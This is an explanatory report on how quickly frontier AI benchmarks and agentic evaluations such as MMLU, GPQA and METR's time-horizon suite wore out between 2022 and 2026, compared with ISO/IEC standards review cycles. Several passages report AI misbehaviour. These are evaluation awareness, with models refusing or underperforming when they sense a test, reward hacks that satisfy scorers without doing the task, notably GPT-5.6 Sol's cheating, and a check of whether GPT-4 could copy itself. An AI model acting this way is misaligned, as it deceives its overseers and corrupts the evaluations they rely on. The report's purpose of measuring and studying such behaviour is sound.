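# How quickly frontier AI evaluation changed between 2022 and 2026, compared with how quickly standards are revised

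## What are frontier AI evaluations and technical standards?

Frontier AI evaluations are structured tests of what the most capable general-purpose AI models can do or tend to do. Technical standards are documents that set out requirements or guidance, agreed by consensus among experts in a recognised standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Governments and companies use both to decide how far to trust an AI system, but the two go out of date at very different speeds.

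In March 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, published a suite of mostly software tasks and a way of measuring how long a task a model can complete. It later enlarged the suite. On 8 May 2026, fourteen months after the first release, a notice appeared on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its results: measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which in practice meant those of the strongest models. An ISO standard from that same March faces its first scheduled review in 2030. ISO/IEC 5259-5, on how organisations should govern the quality of data for machine learning, is a real case from one month earlier. ISO (2025) dates its first edition to February 2025, and the responsible committee may leave the text alone for five years. (From May 2027 ISO replaces its automatic review with a "stability date" that each committee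 sets, as ISO (2026) told its members, but the ceiling for a first edition is still five years.)

The comparison between evaluations and standards is rough. Researchers use a task suite to measure models, while organisations use a data governance standard to decide how to run themselves, so there is no obvious reason the two should become outdated at the same rate. How much the difference in pace matters depends on what each is for.

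### What evaluations are for

The oldest use of evaluations is to compare a new model with the last one. Developers and buyers give both the same tasks and rank the scores to see whether the new one is better. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, describe this as a deliberately generic practice in which evaluators apply one test to many systems rather than examining each on its own terms. They say this makes the systems comparable along one dimension but leaves out most of the context.

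Developers also test a model before release to rule out dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a company's network unaided. If the model succeeds, it has the ability, but a model that fails might still succeed with different tools or more effort. Much of the change in testing since 2022 comes from attempts to make failure stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Regulators and other outsiders need evaluations too, because they cannot judge a model by reading its code. An international network of government institutes from ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, now works on shared methods. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the network's French member advises evaluators with limited resources to start by identifying who will make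 the decision and what result would change the next step.

That advice also helps in judging whether a test is still useful. If every leading model scores about 95% on a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule), it no longer ranks those models. But a regulator can still use it for years to track when small, freely downloadable models reach the same level. A test meant to rule out a danger has a shorter useful life, because once a model passes, the test can no longer rule out the danger for that model.

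### Questions, tasks and trials

The simplest kind of evaluation is a static question set, which the model answers in text, without tools or further steps. Examples include lists of mathematics problems and the American bar exam, on which GPT-4's passing score made headlines. Abdu and Jacobs note that passing the exam is different from practising law.

In an agentic task, the model takes many steps, using tools such as a computer terminal, to reach a goal. METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complex system where each fix exposes a new fault, so the model has to draw on what it has already tried. A thousand separate one-hour problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

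A language model cannot do any of this by itself. It needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory and runs the loop in which it acts, looks at the result and acts again. METR has used two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, as scaffolds. Choosing a good scaffold is part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance in a test. METR's staff first use a small development set of tasks to pick the scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model on a larger test set. Using separate sets stops the staff from tuning the set-up to the test tasks.

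A score therefore measures a model together with a particular scaffold and a certain amount of effort. If somebody writes a better scaffold a year later, the old score will understate what the model can do, even though neither the model nor the test has changed.

Human uplift trials measure how much an AI model improves people's performance on a task. For example, an evaluator might ask sixty biology students to plan a laboratory procedure, with half allowed to search the internet and the other half allowed to use both the internet and an AI model. Graders mark the plans without knowing who had the model, and the difference between the two groups' results is the uplift. Safety officials want to know how much a model helps someone pursue a goal, and a trial like this measures that more directly than a question set does. It also takes longer because the evaluator has to recruit participants.

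### Who writes standards, and why anyone follows them

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a standard as an "agreed-upon way to carry out a technical process", a definition Abdu and Jacobs adopt. Experts develop standards, and a recognised professional body typically approves and publishes them. Some standards specify a measurement in detail, including the apparatus, while others, like the one on data quality, describe how an organisation should assign duties and keep records.

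Much of the international work on AI standards takes place jointly in ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. Experts draft the text in working groups, and committees of national bodies comment and vote, with one vote per country in the joint committees. Under ISO/IEC (2026), the rulebook for this work, consensus "requires the resolution of substantial objections", and its drafters accept that this takes time. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical rules, instead works by "rough consensus". From about the 1980s, groups of private firms also began to write standards among themselves. Abdu and Jacobs note that these consortia were faster because they left out most of the other interested parties.

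Most standards are voluntary, and law is the strongest outside force behind them. Legislators and judges may refer to a standard, and the European Union has a formal procedure for giving standards legal effect. The European Commission asks one or more of three recognised organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a harmonised standard, which turns legal requirements into technical specifications. If the Commission finds that the standard matches the law, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a product which follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, because a company that complies in some other way has to show that it meets the requirements.

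The harmonised standards being prepared for the EU's AI Act cover high-risk AI systems. For general-purpose models, which include frontier models, the Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice, but following it does not bring a presumption of conformity with the Act.

A contract is a simpler way to make a standard binding. A hospital that buys diagnostic software can write a standard into the purchase agreement, which obliges the supplier to conform to it. Suppliers often prove conformity through certification, in which an auditor examines an organisation against a standard and issues a certificate that customers can ask to see. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the auditors themselves. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for certification bodies in general, according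 to *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS. One certificate therefore depends on three documents, and a committee can revise any of them without revising the others.

A standard that customers accept does not automatically satisfy the law. The Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not fit the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and it requested a new standard. A company with a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may therefore still have legal work to do. The certificate also does not show how a particular model scored on a particular test, because auditors assess the organisation's management.

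### Why a benchmark is not a standard

Anyone with a set of questions, a scoring rule and a website can publish a benchmark. Work on a new international standard can begin only after two thirds of the participating countries that vote approve the proposal and at least four or five of those countries promise experts.

Official language often blurs the difference between evaluations and standards. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although the office's main work is evaluation. Abdu and Jacobs think this blurring does harm. In other technical fields, they argue, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. In AI the evaluations came first, and companies and officials now talk about them as though people had already agreed on a standard. New benchmarks appear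 constantly, and there is little consensus on which ones suit which purpose. The companies that sell the models also design and promote many of the tests, and they can pick the ones that make their products look good.

Their evidence consists mainly of company web pages, congressional testimony and policy papers. These sources are good evidence of how people talk about evaluations, but not of whether a benchmark written by an international committee would measure anything better. The two scholars themselves point out that industry has had an outsized role in writing standards as well.

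On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, and in May it warned readers not to rely on its longest measurements, both times by editing a web page. ISO and IEC can also issue corrections, but only for errors or ambiguities inadvertently introduced into the text that could lead to incorrect or unsafe use. Their rules expressly exclude corrections that update outdated information. To make those updates, the committee has to start a revision or an amendment, which is a new project with its own drafts and ballots.

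Some documents fall between evaluations and standards. In 2026, the international network of government institutes completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, with advice on choosing benchmarks, eliciting abilities and keeping results comparable. Unlike most benchmarks, the guidance is backed by experts from several governments. But no national standards bodies voted on it, and it lacks the legal effect of a harmonised standard.

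### Three ways for an evaluation to become obsolete

People call a test obsolete for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

A test's items may be saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the ceiling that the test no longer reliably separates them. Something similar has happened to METR's suite. As the newsletter Understanding AI explained, METR can bracket a model's ability only if the suite includes some tasks that the model solves and others that it fails. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so the upper figure is more than twice the length of any task. Adding harder items fixes saturation without changing the test's design,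 but it can be expensive because somebody has to write the tasks and, in METR's case, pay skilled people to attempt them.

Evaluators may replace a method while its items are still difficult. Once they can put a model into a test network and watch what it does, they might stop relying on a written exam on network security long before the exam stops separating good models from better ones. They can also replace a scoring method. METR grades its tasks automatically, and in follow-up work it found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole. If evaluators came to prefer that kind of judgement, the older scores would be of much less interest, even if none of the tasks had become too easy.

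An assumption behind the test may also fail. Nearly every evaluation assumes that a model behaves in the test as it would in use. A model that recognises that it is probably being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness, might refuse a request that it would grant to an ordinary user, or perform below its ability. Harder test items would not fix this, and the scores might look normal. Evaluators also assume that the model has not seen the test items during training. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, which makes this more likely. Finally, evaluators assume that a model that passes a task has actually done it. METR therefore searches its runs for "reward hacks", in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, and human reviewers check the suspicious ones.

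These kinds of obsolescence also differ in how easily they can be dated. Saturation can usually be dated to within a few months from published scores. A change of method is more gradual, and the best evidence of it is what the leading evaluators stop reporting. An assumption may have failed well before anyone noticed, so the date of discovery is only the latest possible date of the failure. Each is dated separately below because each would affect a standard differently. A committee can avoid the problem of saturation by leaving particular test items out of its text. It can't as easily avoid the problem of a false assumption about how models behave under test, which could undermine even a general requirement to test a model before release.

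## How were frontier models tested in 2022 and 2023, and how quickly did those tests wear out?

In 2022 developers compared language models mainly with static question sets, the best known of which was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). Researchers were already used to replacing their tests. The best models outscored people within a year on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, and its harder successor, SuperGLUE, lasted little longer. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues published MMLU in September 2020, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, and expected its breadth to make it "an enduring and informative goalpost".

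### One exam in 57 subjects

Students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice papers for the American medical licensing exam. The questions range from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has four possible answers. In one mathematics question, 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and the model must work out how many daps equal 42 baps. (The answer is 40.) In a law question, a salesman ignores a sign warning trespassers away, and an explosive buried in the driveway injures him. The model must choose the option that correctly states whether he can recover damages. Hendrycks and colleagues used multiple choice because it is simple to mark, whereas researchers had no agreed way to grade free writing.

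GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, was trained to continue text, not to answer questions, so evaluators had to write a text whose natural continuation was the answer. For MMLU, this text opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, followed by up to five solved examples, the question being tested, and the word "Answer:". Including solved examples is called few-shot prompting (five-shot if there are five), and it shows the model the format without changing the model itself. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability. The score is the percentage of correct answers, and random guessing scores about 25%.

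With this scoring method, the model must answer each question, including the one about daps, immediately with a letter, without writing out any working. Calculation-heavy subjects were among GPT-3's worst. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that it was better at recalling rules such as the order of operations than at applying them, but the lack of written working may also have lowered its scores.

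The largest GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while its three smaller versions did no better than guessing. UnifiedQA, a smaller model that its developers had tuned on other question sets, scored highest at 48.9%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. The team estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using the results of the top 5% of real exam candidates where it had them and educated guesses where it did not. The best model was about 40 points below that estimate, so it seemed reasonable to hope that the test would last.

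### BIG-bench and HELM

Two projects in 2022 tried to test models more broadly. One was BIG-bench, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes as a crowdsourced collection of hundreds of tasks. Its organisers were reacting to the short life of SuperGLUE, on which models had passed human performance within eighteen months (Esposito and Zhang, 2026, *The Benchmark Ceiling*).

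Another problem was that developers tested their models on different things. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) at Stanford University addressed this in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), which used 16 core "scenarios", each a task in a particular domain and language, such as summarising English news. Before HELM, the average model had results for only 17.9% of these scenarios, and some prominent models had no tests in common. The team ran 30 models from 12 organisations itself, raising the average to 96.0%.

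Every model received the same five-shot prompts, which mattered because changes in a prompt's wording and layout could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%. HELM measured seven things, including accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and robustness to small changes such as typing errors. One large model from Microsoft and NVIDIA correctly answered 72.6% of a set of questions about stories, but only 38.9% after the testers introduced such changes.

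HELM took 4,939 runs, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones, which is not much for 30 models. It tested the models under the same conditions but made little attempt at elicitation. Liang and colleagues deliberately kept their prompts plain, and accepted that better ones, such as prompts that get a model to reason in writing first, would certainly have raised the scores.

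### What OpenAI relied on for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published with the model in March 2023, shows what leading practice looked like at the time. It gives most prominence to about thirty exams and contests written for people. GPT-4 reached roughly the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had reached the 10th. It was much weaker at competitive programming, where its rating was below the 5th percentile on one site and it solved 3 of 45 hard problems on another.

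The report also covers seven academic benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, compared with 75.2% for the best earlier system, including those tuned for the test. It scored above 90% on three others, which cover school science, everyday common sense and school mathematics, so those tests had little room to show further improvement when GPT-4 was released. It scored 67.0% on HumanEval, where the model writes short Python functions, which left plenty of room.

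OpenAI left BIG-bench out of GPT-4's results after discovering that parts of it had accidentally been included in the training data. One of the broadest test collections of 2022 was therefore useless for measuring the most prominent model of 2023, although nobody had shown that its tasks were too easy. OpenAI scored each human exam with and without the questions it had found in the training data, and published the lower score.

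The safety tests, which OpenAI describes in an attached document called a system card, also consisted largely of single prompts and single replies. Staff wrote prompts to draw out hate speech, advice on self-harm and help with crime, and automatic classifiers and human reviewers checked the replies for this material. GPT-4 responded to forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. On RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of prompts, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. It also scored higher than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods.

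Most of these numbers measure what the model was willing to write. A refusal is evidence that training has taught a model to decline, but it is little evidence of how much the model could help someone who got round the refusal, which OpenAI acknowledged users could still do. To learn more about the model's ability, the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022. More than 50 of them, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, probed versions of the model and reported what they found. OpenAI considered this very useful but not comprehensive, and noted that most of the participants had ties to English-speaking Western countries. Their findings also didn't include a score that could be compared with the next model's. The system card mentions one trial of a different kind, in which an outside group made a preliminary check of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources.

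### From launch score to ceiling

Scores on MMLU were already rising faster than forecasters expected before GPT-4. In March 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.6%. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) notes that expert forecasters had predicted 63.4% for June 2023, so Chinchilla beat the forecast fifteen months early. GPT-4 scored almost 19 points higher than Chinchilla the following year.

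MMLU scores rose little after GPT-4. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, which is less than four points above GPT-4's score two years earlier. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score much above 93% is practically impossible. GPT-4 had come within seven points of that limit 30 months after MMLU appeared. Since 2024, every frontier model has scored between 88% and 93%.

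Lee suggests that differences within this range could be random noise. Developers use different prompts, and models may disagree with a faulty answer key in different ways. Either could easily produce a gap of a point or two. Chance in which questions were included can't be the whole explanation, because with about 14,000 test questions the standard error of a 90% score is only a quarter of a percentage point.

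Developers kept publishing MMLU scores for some time after the leading models' scores had bunched together. Lee wrote in April 2026 that companies had stopped "in the last year", or about 55 to 67 months after the test appeared. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) covers four frontier models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. By August 2026, none of the four had a published MMLU score. The Indian company Sarvam AI did publish one, 90.6%.

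GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, also wore out, and in less time. Specialists wrote it in 2023 to be "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant field got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of over half an hour per question. Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts answered wrongly.

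In November 2023 GPT-4 scored 38.8% on GPQA Diamond. About two years later, the five best models in Akhtar and colleagues' data scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. By August 2026 the best score in Agarwal and Jain's survey was 94.1%. This rise took 33 months, even though it began from a lower score than GPT-3's on MMLU and far more effort had gone into making GPQA's questions hard than MMLU's.

A score of 94.1% leaves about twelve questions unsolved, and any further improvement has to come from those twelve. In Esposito and Zhang's simple model, a question's power to separate frontier models is φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the question has leaked into training data or become predictable. The function φ peaks at zero, so a question separates models best when its difficulty is close to the best models'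 ability. As c rises, the easy questions stop contributing and only the hardest remain useful. Esposito and Zhang add that writing replacements becomes steadily more expensive, because few people are expert enough. Their labour-market data on that point come from micro1, a platform that deals in such expertise, so the claim about cost deserves more caution than the logic of the formula.

### A formula for saturation

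Akhtar and colleagues tried to replace the vague phrase "near the ceiling" with a measure that anyone can calculate from a leaderboard. If the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable but well below the highest level that seems attainable, they call this stagnation rather than saturation, because a new kind of model might still score higher.

Their index starts from the scores of the top five models, written as fractions from s₁ (the best) to s₅. Each score has a standard error, a measure of how much it might have changed with a different sample of similar questions. For a score s on n questions, the usual formula is √(s(1 − s)/n). Akhtar and colleagues replace n with an "effective" size, √n, because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand and the team did not want the longest to dominate. MMLU's 14,079 test questions therefore count as about 119.

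To illustrate the calculation with invented scores, suppose a benchmark has 400 questions and the top five models score 92%, 91%, 90%, 89% and 88%.

1. The gap between the first and the fifth model is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04.
2. The effective number of questions is 400^0.5 = 20.
3. The standard error of the gap is √((0.92 × 0.08 + 0.88 × 0.12)/20), or about 0.095.
4. The normalised range, R, is the gap divided by its standard error: 0.04/0.095, or about 0.42.
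5. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which here comes to about 0.84.

The index is 1 when the top models have the same score, which makes R zero, and it falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. In the invented example, the fifth model's score would have to drop to about 86% before the benchmark's saturation no longer counted as high.

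Using n^0.5 instead of n changes the index a great deal. For the five GPQA Diamond scores from late 2025, with 198 questions, the formula gives an index of about 0.88, which is high, while the ordinary standard error gives about 0.16, which is low. When the team switched to the full n on all its benchmarks, the ranking stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the index's five bands, although most moved only to a neighbouring band. The index is therefore fairly good for judging which of two benchmarks is more worn, but poor for determining exactly how many are worn out.

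The index also measures only half of the definition, because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. Models clustered at middling scores therefore get a high index too. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, has an index of 0.99, although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues themselves regard that as stagnation.

### Sixty benchmarks compared

The team applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, between 1 and 114 months old, drawn mostly from developers' own reports and highly cited papers. It found 29 with an index of at least 0.7, including 14 with at least 0.9. It also found that 42.9% of benchmarks less than 24 months old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The difference is not statistically significant, and the sample is so small that reclassifying a few benchmarks would remove most of it.

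A regression that accounted for many properties at once gave a somewhat firmer result. Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors, with older and shorter benchmarks more saturated. The effect of length is partly built into the index, however, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same scores. Age has no such role in the formula, so its link to saturation is more interesting. The team thinks the cause is repeated optimisation against an unchanging target, but its data cannot prove this.

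Some popular remedies showed no benefit. Benchmarks with secret test questions were about as saturated as public ones, and those that require written answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. The comparison of answer formats is reasonably balanced, with 31 benchmarks against 28. Akhtar and colleagues reject the idea that privacy slows saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, and four cases could hardly have revealed a moderate benefit. Questions written by experts did seem to last better than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

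These figures support the view that question sets wear out quickly, since more than two in five were saturated within two years. But they don't support the idea that benchmarks have a fixed lifespan or age at a steady rate. Nearly half of the benchmarks over five years old had not reached the threshold, and the average index was almost the same for the youngest group (0.51) as for the middle one (0.52).

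The study's design also limits what it can show about benchmark lifespans, because it takes one snapshot of each leaderboard and does not follow benchmarks over time. Benchmarks from developers' reports generally had to appear in at least five of them to qualify, so tests that every developer dropped right away are probably missing. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) interpret the result with similar caution in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies. They treat saturation as specific to a group of models, a date and a testing method, and they see no single raw score at which every benchmark is saturated. These findings do not support a standard that requires tests to be replaced after a fixed period, such as three years.

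### Harder questions

When the old question sets became saturated, developers added harder ones. MMLU-Pro is a more difficult version of MMLU. In early 2025, Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, and many others published Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions in subjects from chemistry to law. According to Lee, the best score on it was 13.4% at its release and 44.7% by April 2026. Its saturation index was 0.22, and more than 11 points separated the first- and fifth-ranked models.

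Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, ranked it first among 158 benchmarks. Their data come from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026, and each benchmark's overall mark combines three parts, with about a third of the weight on each:

- Discrimination rises with the spread of the models' scores and with the share of model pairs that differ by more than a small margin.
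- Anti-saturation is the room left above current scores, adjusted for the strength of the models and for the trend projected 30 days ahead.
- Impact is the share of models with a published result, with stronger models counting for more.

To avoid circular reasoning, the team judges a model's strength from every benchmark except the one being examined. MMLU-Pro ranks 57th and MMLU ranks 126th.

Humanity's Last Exam ranks first in large part because of its popularity, as 56 of the 117 models had a published score on it. If the index used only its other two parts, with their original weights, the exam would fall behind SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming work, and ZeroBench, a set of visual questions for which only six models had results. Popularity also raises the rank of tests that models have nearly exhausted. A set of questions from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination,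 a contest for school students, ranks 16th because 61 of the models had results on it. Zhu and colleagues, some of whom work for the model developer Alibaba, checked their index against tests they already considered worn out or still useful, and it clearly separated the two groups. They acknowledge that this shows only that the ranking is plausible.

Question sets were therefore still in regular use in 2026, and GPQA Diamond could still separate weaker models, though it no longer separated the best ones very well. In the August survey by Agarwal and Jain, the best frontier model scored 94.1%, the best of a group of smaller models scored 87.2%, and the best Indian model scored 78.7%.

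But developers were changing how they used the questions. The best result on Humanity's Last Exam in the same survey is 64.7%, from Claude Opus 5, on a version of the test that allows tools. That score is not directly comparable with the series from 13.4% to 44.7%, because a model with tools is no longer taking a static test, even if the questions are the same.

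## How did testing move from questions to long tasks carried out by AI agents?

ARC Evals was the outside group that checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself. It was a team at the Alignment Research Center and later became METR. In 2023 it published results on twelve tasks related to self-copying, which ranged from searching a file system for a password to setting up a language model on a new server. The team built agents by putting GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude into simple scaffolds, and these agents completed only the easiest tasks.

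That was reassuring, but a dozen tasks that models mostly fail are a poor way to measure progress. If one model passes four tasks and the next passes five, nobody can tell whether the new model is slightly or much better. METR needed many more tasks and a scale for comparing them, and it chose the time a skilled person needs to complete each task.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Of its 170 tasks, 66 take a person only seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97, mostly from a collection called HCAST, take between one minute and about 30 hours. In one of these, which takes people 56 minutes, the model must write a script that converts data from one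 format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. The last seven are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench and count as eight hours each.

METR measures a model on these tasks in five steps.

1. Skilled professionals, with an average of about five years' experience, attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the model. In the HCAST trials they earned bonuses for success and for speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
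2. The model attempts each task in six independent runs (eight in the 2025 study). Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.
3. A program scores each run, and METR converts the score to a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, such as how fast the finished code runs, the pass mark represents human performance.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
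5. The length at which this curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.

The curve has the formula p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Fitting the curve gives the horizon, h, and β, which determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, so p is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from ten minutes to twenty counts as the same step as going from one hour to two.

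Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which is enough to calculate β. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so β × ln(59/15) must equal ln 4, and β is 1.39/1.37, or almost exactly 1. When β is 1, the odds of success equal the 50% horizon divided by the task's length. The odds are therefore 59 to 4 for a four-minute task (a 94% chance), 59 to 120 for a two-hour task (33%), and 59 to 480 for an eight-hour task (11%).

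These percentages are averages over tasks that differ a lot, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of completing each two-hour task. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

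Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of models released since 2019 against their release dates and found that the horizon had doubled about every 212 days (95% confidence interval 171 to 249). They trust this rate more than any single model's horizon, because a suite whose tasks were unusually easy for their length would make every model's horizon too long but hardly change the rate.

Long tasks also reveal kinds of failure that a multiple-choice exam cannot. Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause. In 12 of 31 failures, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work. OpenAI's later model o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failures, but gave up too early in 16. Some of the progress between the two models was therefore in recovering from mistakes, which an evaluator can see only if the task is long enough for the model to make a mistake and try to correct it.

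### A suite that kept running out of hard tasks

By the end of 2025 the best models were succeeding at most of METR's tasks. In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15, and revised 53 others, for a total of 228. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or tasks that a model could pass without doing the work. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the measurements of strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

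The new tasks also changed the results for models that had not changed. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of the late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because older models' horizons fell and newer ones' rose, the trend became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and says this happens when a suite grows without rigid selection criteria. The new doubling time is within the old one's margin of error (129 to 211 days), but reports of a doubling time should still identify the suite used.

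METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the lengths of the others, partly because timing people is expensive. If four experts each spent 40 hours on a task, at the $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues use for an engineer's salary, the task would cost about $23,000. Many attempts also fail. In the 2025 study, only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded.

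Adding long tasks also helps only briefly. If horizons double every four months, doubling the length of a suite's tasks keeps it useful for only four more months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already calls the enlarged suite "nearly saturated".

Claude Opus 4.6 made this obvious. In mid-January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, now on METR's staff, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. As Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR soon put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra decided that the forecast had been much too cautious, but did not take the 12-hour figure literally because its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May, 99 days after the enlarged suite came out.

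When METR (2026) began to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR normally counts cheating as failure, and under that rule Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours, as R&D World reported. Counting the cheating runs as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work at the upper end. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

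For its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) based its capability testing on five tasks, which it ran over ten business days. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. Five difficult tasks can support a judgement about whether a model would greatly speed up AI research, which was METR's question, but they can't be used to plot the model on a trend line with earlier models.

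On 20 November 2026, METR updated its time-horizon plot as part of a wider study of the abilities that could speed up AI research, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones. The time horizon's growth had not slowed on tasks that a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing figures from the news site The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

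The results were weaker on work that calls for judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, according to which METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. According to the same coverage, METR rated the designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two statements don't fit together very well, but both describe models that are improving and that an employer would not yet rely on for this work. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects that trends on tasks like these will stay hard to establish. A program can't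 grade them, so each new result depends on people's opinions.

### SWE-bench Verified

Model developers quoted SWE-bench Verified, an agentic test that OpenAI released in August 2024, much more often in their announcements. It has 500 real problems that users and programmers reported in open-source Python projects such as Django and matplotlib. For each problem, the model receives the project's code and the report, and edits the code. It passes if the edited code passes automatic tests. The benchmark is called "Verified" because professional software developers checked problems from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, to remove those with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

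When SWE-bench Verified was released, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about a third of its problems. By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about four fifths. In February 2026, eighteen months after the release, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives OpenAI's two reasons in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026): models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

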